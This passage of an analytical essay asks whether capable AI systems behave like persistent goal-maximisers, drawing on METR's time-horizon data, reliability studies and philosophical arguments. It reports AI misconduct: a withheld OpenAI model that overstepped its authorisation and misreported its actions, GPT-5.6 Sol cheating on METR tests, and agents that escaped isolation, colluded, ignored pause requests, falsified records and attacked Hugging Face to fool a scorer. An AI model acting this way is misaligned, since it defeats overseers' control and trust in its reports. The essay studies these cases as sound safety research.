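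Measurements at the top of the range are now very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

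The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalise a mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource.

Some figures suggest that models are reliable only on much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their own companies. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

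Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows a project well may finish up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the extrapolated horizons would still be three or four times too long. That error would be much smaller than the headline one, but large enough to disappoint a customer who had planned around the extrapolated horizons.

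### A half-life for AI agents

Few customers would pay for a system that fails half the time, so they need to know how much shorter a task must be before the system becomes dependable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t,

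P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ H),

where H is the 50% horizon. If the system has an even chance of finishing Monday's work correctly, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, multiply H by ln p ÷ ln 0.5. For 80% this gives 0.322, and for 99% it gives 0.0145, so a system with a 10-hour horizon at 50% would have one of 3.2 hours at 80% and only about 9 minutes at 99%.

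Ord thought that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. A possible explanation is that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, all of which have to go right, and that the systems are bad at recovering from mistakes. Nagel called such recovery persistence, so the shape of the curve might show how well an agent recovers from mistakes as well as how often it reaches its goal.

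Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible formula to the same data, one that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ H)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so a system that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. A falling rate is better news for very long tasks, but worse news for a buyer who needs high reliability on short ones:

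| Success rate required | Longest task if the failure rate is constant (k = 1) | Longest task if it falls (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | about 30 seconds |

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be even wider. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have given it 93 minutes at 80%, and a k of 0.6 would have given it 44. Ord had expected the wide gap to produce an unusually low k, as it does for humans, and said he was puzzled that it didn't, though the data on any single model are noisy.

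A firm that wants to automate its payroll needs to know the 99% horizons, but nobody can measure them well. Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit the available data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's implies a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two apart at very high success rates.

The falling failure rate may also be partly an effect of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Lengthening tasks from zero to one hour lowers the average success rate by 27%, because so many of the hard ones fail. Lengthening them from four hours to five lowers it by only 7%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Someone who looked only at the average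 would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. For five leading models on the original tasks, Zhao found evidence in METR's repeated runs against a failure rate that stays level or falls on average. On the newer and larger set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and Zhao says that resolving the question will require experiments with the same task at several lengths. For now, METR's curves don't show whether agents have become more persistent or have just learned to do more kinds of task.

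### The same task five times

Repeated runs matter to customers because they show which tasks an agent can reliably do. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. Both average 60%, but the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over all tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.04. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and made the software tools fail 20% of the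 time.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. The models handled broken tools and unfamiliar formats well, but many did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Recent models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

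METR's data look more encouraging. According to figures Zhao cites, in 83% of its sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. That is partly because METR's tasks range from very short to very long, so many are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. Requiring four successes in a row still cuts a model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3.

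Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. But their results help explain why so many buyers keep a person involved. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may work well as an assistant to a programmer who reviews its work but be unacceptable as her replacement. They think this is how coding assistants became so popular despite their mistakes. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argued that record results on METR's tests wouldn't by themselves persuade American companies to hand over control.

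If that is the whole explanation, the preference for human approval will weaken as systems become more reliable. Grace's argument holds only if buyers still want limits when the system works, because they dislike what a very determined system does to reach its goal.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had to choose between determination and limits in a new model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, and the model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the plan after internal tests.

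Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Customers would presumably have liked this improvement. But the model was worse at staying within what its user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and communication, and described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

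This is close to what Grace predicted, because a system that was more persistent in finishing its task was also less attractive to release. However, it is only one case, and OpenAI hasn't published how often the model overstepped its limits or how much harm it would have done. OpenAI also hasn't given up on persistence, and intends to find the cause of the problem and keep refining the model. If it can train a model to keep working when it meets obstacles and still stay within its limits, it will have good reason to sell it.

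Customers played no direct part in the decision, because none of them had been offered the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different OpenAI model had got round restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September, and that the company had then suspended much of its work with its most capable systems. It also reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined calls for slower development that month. A company in that position might hold back a product to protect its reputation, to keep regulators away or because its staff thought the product was dangerous, even if many customers would have bought it.

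### Whose choice was it?

Much of the evidence about limits on AI has the same problem, because outside pressure may explain the limits. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every prescription an AI system suggests may be responding to the law, and a bank might keep a human reviewer because it fears a scandal. Grace's argument is about what buyers would choose for themselves, so these cases support it only if the hospital and the bank would have done the same without that pressure.

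The settings in Claude Code are better evidence of what buyers want, because an individual user can usually turn off the requirement to approve the system's actions, and most new users leave at least some of it on. They may do so only because the system is unfamiliar, since users turn approval off more often with practice. Learning what buyers want in the long run would require following users who already trust the system to succeed and seeing which restrictions they keep.

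Market data also cover only the products that developers decide to sell. If companies hold back the models that overstep most, nobody can tell from sales what customers think of them.

These figures are even less useful for telling whether a system resembles a maximiser. If a customer-service system that follows fixed rules resolves as many cases as one that compares every possible action, the seller charges the same for both, the buyer gives McKinsey the same answer, and METR might well measure the same time horizon.

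OpenAI's tests came closer to distinguishing such systems, because they showed what the model did when it could go beyond its instructions. Even then, a model might overstep because it had compared the likely results and judged overstepping best, or because training had given it a general habit of continuing to act.

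## Do difficult objectives require new and unexpected methods?

The model that OpenAI held back overstepped its limits while trying to finish its work. In 2022, Jenner and Treutlein had predicted that the side effects of AI systems would become more dangerous as people gave them harder things to do. The prediction belongs to their main reply to Grace, which has four premises:

1. People will want AI systems to achieve some objectives that nobody can achieve at present, such as preventing all diseases.
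2. A system that reliably achieves such an objective must have found a new way to do it.
3. Most new ways of achieving very difficult objectives include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make a system achieve a sufficiently difficult objective without taking harmful steps.

They conclude that such systems will be dangerous whether or not they maximise a utility function.

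Few people would deny that humanity wants things it can't yet achieve. But Jenner and Treutlein also expect people to set objectives that are harder than disempowering humanity. Their example is making sure nobody ever builds an AI that destroys the world, which they think would be harder than taking over the world. They admit this judgement rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

A reader objected that the difficulty of overpowering humanity isn't fixed. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern army could presumably have done it with fewer. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone's weapons have improved. AI systems might similarly help people keep other AI systems in check. The reply was that this depends on methods for using AI to supervise AI, which nobody knew how to make work well enough.

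### New to people, or against the rules?

Jenner and Treutlein say it is almost a tautology that a system must find new routes to an objective that nobody can achieve. That is true if "new" means only that nobody has done it before. But a new method can respect every limit people have set, and a forbidden method can be very old:

| | Within the limits people set | Outside those limits |
|---|---|---|
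| Familiar method | A courier takes a well-known short cut | A pupil copies the answers from the teacher's desk |
| New method | AlphaGo plays its 37th move against Lee Sedol | A system deceives its overseers in a way they hadn't thought possible |

The tautology implies that a system's method falls in the bottom row, but most of the danger is in the right-hand column. Showing that the method also falls in that column takes a further argument.

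A new result can also come from a great many ordinary steps. Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for an untreatable disease, and each compound on its list has a 1 in 5,000 chance of working. Its staff have time to test 100 compounds, which gives them about a 2% chance of finding a drug. An AI system that runs the same standard test on 10,000 compounds has a chance of

1 − (4,999 ÷ 5,000)^10,000 = 86%.

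The system fairly reliably achieves something nobody could achieve before, but a technician watching it work would see nothing strange. Jenner and Treutlein could call the whole search a new route, but then a new route may be nothing more than 10,000 routine tests, and there is much less reason to expect manipulation along the way. The search does need resources, but "acquiring resources" includes placing an order that a manager could approve, as well as theft.

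This works only when scale is all that's missing. If one compound in a trillion worked, 10,000 tests would almost certainly find nothing, and the system would need a better method.

Companies already combine ordinary jobs into results that no individual could produce, and Jenner and Treutlein don't think companies threaten humanity as a whole. A company has a limited number of staff, who only partly share its aims and are expensive to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to grow far beyond those limits. It is therefore less reassuring that each step is ordinary when a system can take millions of steps before anyone reviews the result.

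### Why long tasks might need a fixed target

Ordinary steps also go wrong, and something has to decide what to do next. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that this is why the ability to do long tasks correlates with wanting. He has in mind work such as a large and novel engineering project, or a long series of books whose early volumes prepare for later ones. Such work keeps running into obstacles. A system that switched to something else at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish probably keeps returning to some target. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI systems came to succeed at these tasks without also coming to want things more, in his behaviourist sense.

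In a passage that a commenter quoted below the essay, Soares explains why writing out the whole plan in advance doesn't avoid this for something like a programme of biological experiments. If each experiment has three possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, a complete plan for 20 experiments has to cover 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. A scientist who thinks after each result has to deal with only 20 results, so it takes far less work to have something that reasons as it goes.

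This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of instructions when each step depends on the last. It is weaker for the drug search, where the 10,000 tests are independent of each other.

In the critical review posted below *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the reviewer calls the main point obvious but important. When a model doesn't try hard to complete long tasks by itself, people who worry about AI are relieved, while people who want to sell it are disappointed and try to fix it. As the sellers make progress, the others lose their reason for relief. The reviewer thinks a talent for unconventional solutions is similarly linked to a talent for cheating.

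### Wanting what you are told to want

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares had overstated the link. A system might be excellent at answering "Which action would most increase X?" without wanting X. To test this, someone can ask it the same question about a different outcome, Y. If it answers just as well, it has a general skill at predicting the consequences of actions, and the user chooses the target by choosing the question.

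Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, or to test it. In his view, Soares's definition of wanting also covers a model that suggests ways round obstacles when a user asks for them, but that kind of wanting gives the model no reason to undermine tests or safety measures. He said that switching between the two senses of "wanting" "seems like a sleight of hand".

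This reply still works with 3.5 billion sequences, because the user can ask again after every result. Another commenter suggested training a system that way. For a six-month project, a person would review each hour of work and rate how well it seemed to serve the project. The system would then learn to do what looks good to a reviewer after an hour, rather than to bring about the final outcome by any means available. Such a system might be less effective, though the commenter didn't claim to know by how much.

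Defenders of Soares answered that the model is only one part of the system. They argued that if a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step toward X and carries out the answers, the program and the model together pursue X past every obstacle. Jenner and Treutlein likewise treat an AI adviser and its user as one system, though in their example a person carries out the plans.

Christiano's reply is a strong answer to the fear that a system will resist a change of plan, since a user who wants to stop can stop asking. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that routes to difficult objectives contain harmful steps. If manipulating a regulator is the action that would most increase X, a model that answers accurately will recommend it, whether or not the model has goals.

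The range of obstacles a system can overcome also matters. Another commenter observed that a chess program, which Soares had used as an example of wanting, makes excellent long plans but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. The program reliably overcomes every obstacle that consists of a legal chess move, but it doesn't overcome any other kind.

Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but not mainly because their tasks would be longer. He thought a system trained to earn high reward in many different settings was particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that had usually accompanied it. On this view, the warning sign would be a system that tries to get a high score.

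### Caring about the means

People can care about how they act as well as what they achieve, and the reviewer's point about integrity is that a system can too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

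He uses the example to examine *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. He thinks arguments about AI risk often run together three claims:

- *Goal Realization:* some things, such as power, would improve the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
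- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money's usefulness establishes only the first of these. Most people also pursue money by working for a salary. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anybody seeks control of the world, partly because most people don't want it.

Jenner and Treutlein's premise about harmful steps is a claim about which plans are available, so it is closest to Goal Realization. Suppose that 90 of the 100 workable plans for an objective involve manipulating somebody. A system that chose between them without regard to manipulation would very probably choose a harmful plan, but a system that rejected manipulation would still have ten plans left. The number of harmful plans therefore matters only if developers can't make systems avoid them, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth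 premise.

#### Shuffling the rewards

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. The theorem concerns what happens when the same rewards are reassigned to different states in every possible way.

In a simplified case, a robot will end up permanently in one of six states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is being switched off. The highest reward falls on "switched off" in only one-sixth of the possible arrangements of rewards. In the other five-sixths, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. The theorem covers much more complicated environments and shows that moving to where more options remain open tends to be best across the possible arrangements.

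Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He also describes a variation, Dreamland, which replaces the single switched-off state with 95 harmless states where the robot counts sheep and can never leave. A harmless state then has the highest reward in 95% of the arrangements. If counting arrangements predicted behaviour, developers could make robots safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it doesn't, we can't learn much from the original result about how robots will behave either.

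His last objection is that training doesn't shuffle rewards. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it isn't just luck that those numbers aren't swapped. A system trained on a lot of human writing might likewise be very unlikely to end up with the reversed values.

This is convincing against arguments that only count possible goals. But Jenner and Treutlein expect that training will tend to produce a particular kind of mistake.

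#### Small errors everywhere, or one large error

Suppose U is how good each outcome really is, and U′ is the measure that a system pursues. If the two never differ by more than a small amount ε (epsilon), the system does little harm by choosing the outcome s′ that scores best on U′ instead of the truly best outcome s*:

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

If a measure is never wrong by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, the outcome it scores highest is at most 2 points worse than the best one. Jenner and Treutlein accept this, but they worry about a measure that is almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, a system that learns from people's ratings might give 100 points to an outcome in which it has tampered with all the sensors, because everything then looks fine to the raters, when the outcome might really be worth nothing.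 A weak system would never find that outcome, but one that searched hard enough would choose it over everything else.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will be so crude. In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run trials of cancer drugs. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that modern models understand instructions well enough to recognise that a stated goal isn't meant to override everything else.

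The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o could identify what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do when it has failed at a task for two days and the only method left is one it can recognise as wrong.

### Adapting and coding

Some recent evidence fits Soares's view that success at longer tasks depends on coping with surprises. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed short artificial tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability, to see whether they could predict how agents would do on SWE-bench, a set of software problems that takes much longer to run. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at r = 0.95, which means a straight line fitted to the results would account for about 90% of the variation in SWE-bench scores. Three other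 tests correlated at above 0.8.

Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their predictions had large error bars. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that better models tend to do better at everything. The results would support Soares only if adaptability predicted success better on long tasks than on short ones without obstacles. The study also shows nothing about objectives that nobody can achieve, because programmers can already solve this kind of software problem.

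### Eleven hours or 270

A test in June 2026 is more relevant to the difference between new methods and forbidden ones. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same testing software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

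The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | (beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably) |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doubted that the model was far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores and the general trend.

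The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 24 because they concern different objectives, roughly "solve the task as set" and "solve it or cheat". An observer who took the model's objective to be only "pass the test" would conclude that the model was reliable at very long tasks, and a customer who relied on that conclusion would be badly disappointed.

Some evidence also suggests that difficulty encouraged the cheating. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so every recorded attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. This fits Jenner and Treutlein's expectation only loosely, because longer tasks may also contain more faults to exploit. METR adds that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

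METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because a developer that can detect cheating and concealment would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

(OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

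### The attack on Hugging Face

About two weeks after METR published these results, OpenAI's agents cheated on a much larger scale, and outside the test. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to break into a given program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

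Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

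The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had already worked out the answer they needed to submit without doing the task, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the actual scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

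#### Determined pursuit

On one reading, the agents were pursuing an outcome, much as Soares described. They tried many methods and kept going for days. When OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using to communicate, wiping their earlier messages, the agents found another way to use it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway. This is a serious problem for Thorstad's inference from GPT-4o, because these agents, like GPT-4o, gave the right moral reasons, but then acted against them.

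The outcome they were pursuing is harder to identify. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for others, which they would not have done if they had cared only about their own scores. Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, then ran it after another agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers", which may have come from training agents to work in teams. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so as a group they did not look like a single utility maximiser.

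The agents failed to fool the scorer in the way they intended, so they never reached their target, like the salmon heading for a dried-up stream. Jenner and Treutlein's definition therefore doesn't count them as goal-directed towards that target, although they did real harm while trying. It does count them as goal-directed towards some intermediate outcomes, such as gaining access to other computers, which they achieved repeatedly.

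#### A badly specified task

Another reading is that the agents did what their makers had in effect asked for. Training is a more likely cause than the written instructions, which stated clearly which weakness an agent had to use. The agents discussed this rule at length. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Some of this behaviour earned reward, so training strengthened it.

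This is close to what Christiano expected from systems trained for reward in many settings, and to Jenner and Treutlein's sensor example. The agents tried to make the record show a proper solution, whether or not there was one. They also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small tests of such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

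#### Faulty test conditions

The test was also unusual. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the others. The agents most involved were also allowed a very large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested the same kind of task with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

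These conditions clearly made a big difference, but they can't be the whole explanation. Some agents saw the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

Impossible tasks also arise outside tests. A customer might tell a delivery system to get a parcel across town by six without knowing that every road is closed, or tell a business system to cut costs by a fifth while keeping every supplier, when it can't do both. If no permitted method works, a system that never gives up will keep looking for a forbidden one, and any system that succeeds must have used one. In these cases, Jenner and Treutlein's near-tautology applies to the right-hand column of the table as well as the bottom row, and to old methods as much as new ones.

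One remedy is to make giving up acceptable. OpenAI says it is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A system trained this way would fail at some tasks that a more persistent one would complete, which is a disadvantage for buyers. But when a task is impossible, the owner misses no legitimate result if the system stops.

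#### What the agents' case adds to the argument

The three readings are compatible. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to try other methods, training had taught them that other methods could work, and they persisted until some of them found a way out. Together, these readings support Jenner and Treutlein's view that a system can be dangerous without being a maximiser. They also support the premise about resources, since the agents gained access and information that would be useful for many purposes.

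They give less support to the claim that difficulty itself leads to danger. The agents' objective was to pass a faulty test, not to do something valuable that humans had never done. The attack was serious, but there is no sign that the agents were pursuing anything like the control over humanity that Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

Some of the details are also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They caught the copies making mistakes, and couldn't rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, was misleading them about it.

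A better test of the argument from difficulty would use tasks that are hard but possible within the rules, and would give agents a safe way to stop. Researchers could then make the tasks harder in stages and count how often agents broke the rules. Jenner and Treutlein's argument implies that the count should rise even when a permitted solution exists. If it rose only once the tasks became impossible, the main causes of the rule-breaking would be setting impossible tasks and rewarding agents that never stop.

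## Do more capable systems act more like utility maximisers?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days, but as a group they didn't act like a single utility maximiser. Their successors might, if greater capability alone makes systems act more like maximisers. Coherence arguments give some reason to expect this effect, and since 2025 several research groups have looked for signs of it in language models.

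These groups have measured different things. Some test whether a model gives consistent answers about what it prefers. Others test whether it does much the same thing on every attempt, or keeps to a task when something distracts it. A maximiser would also pursue one goal across very different situations, which is much harder to test. For example, someone might tell every pollster that she values her health above everything else and still eat cake for lunch every day. Both her answers and her behaviour would be consistent, but she wouldn't be maximising her health.

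### A goal slot and an engine

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith describes two ways a goal-directed system might work inside. A *clean* system holds its goal in something like a slot, separate from the knowledge and planning ability it uses to pursue that goal. Changing the goal in the slot would redirect all the system's abilities towards the new one. In a *messy* system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and nobody could neatly separate its goals from its beliefs and skills.

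Carlsmith admits that the distinction isn't fully clear to him, and he treats it as a matter of degree. He thinks humans are somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often fairly well on the first try. But they also take a cookie without deciding to as they pass the jar, and many follow a rule such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating each time whether honesty serves their goals.

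Carlsmith expects the kind of work a system does to affect how much it reasons explicitly about means and ends. Such reasoning is very useful if the system has to adapt to many environments, but good habits may be better if it has to be fast and efficient in a narrow range of them. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts would fail her if she moved to cryptocurrency. He therefore thinks AI systems at human level, and even somewhat above it, may remain partly messy.

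That wouldn't make them safe, because humans are messy too and some seek power very effectively. But it would make the systems harder to predict. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, while the other is an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal charities. The advocate would probably do the job worse despite trying his best, because his compassion would keep interfering with the work. A messy system given a new goal might likewise be unable to apply its old skills fully.

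Grace's tidying robot, with its huge collection of reflexes, is an extreme case of messiness. Even a clean system needn't be a maximiser with a fixed goal, since its user might give it a different goal every morning. Carlsmith suspects that relying too heavily on the idea of an expected utility maximiser may be one of the main mistakes in thinking about AI alignment.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

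The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which outcome each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

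They treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ (mu) and a variance σ² (sigma squared), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the model's choices.

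Suppose a model chooses the fall in poverty over the money 84% of the time, and the money over the kayak 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices, because Φ(1) is 84%. With those utilities, the model should choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 98% of the time, because Φ(2) is 98%. If it instead chose the kayak half the time, no utilities would fit all three results. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes is therefore a real finding, unlike the fact that a model's behaviour maximises some utility function, which Shah showed is true of any behaviour.

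The fit improved steadily with model capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models were also more decisive and less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models treated gambles as a utility maximiser would. A gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. More capable models made choices that fit this rule more closely, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

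These experiments all test whether a model's answers are consistent. Another experiment came closer to testing behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

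That is a possible explanation, but a model that names a painting is still answering a question. It might answer consistently because it has learned from human writing how people usually rank such things. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models were also more alike, and suggested that this was because developers train them on much of the same text. A model could learn a very orderly ranking in this way without gaining any tendency to bring about the outcomes at the top.

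A researcher could test whether a model acts on its ranking by giving it an unrelated job, such as sorting invoices, with an unmentioned chance to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. A maximiser with those utilities would take the chance unless doing so sacrificed too much of something else it valued, while a model that merely answers consistently might carry on sorting.

### When the model may answer "no preference"

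Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how much of one good a model would trade for another. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose.

They compared every pair of the same 11 countries using two scales. One had four possible answers, all of which favoured one country or the other, while the other scale added "no preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. On the five-point scale, it answered "no preference" for every pair. (Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and didn't calculate rates of exchange, so they repeated the general finding and not the exact method.)

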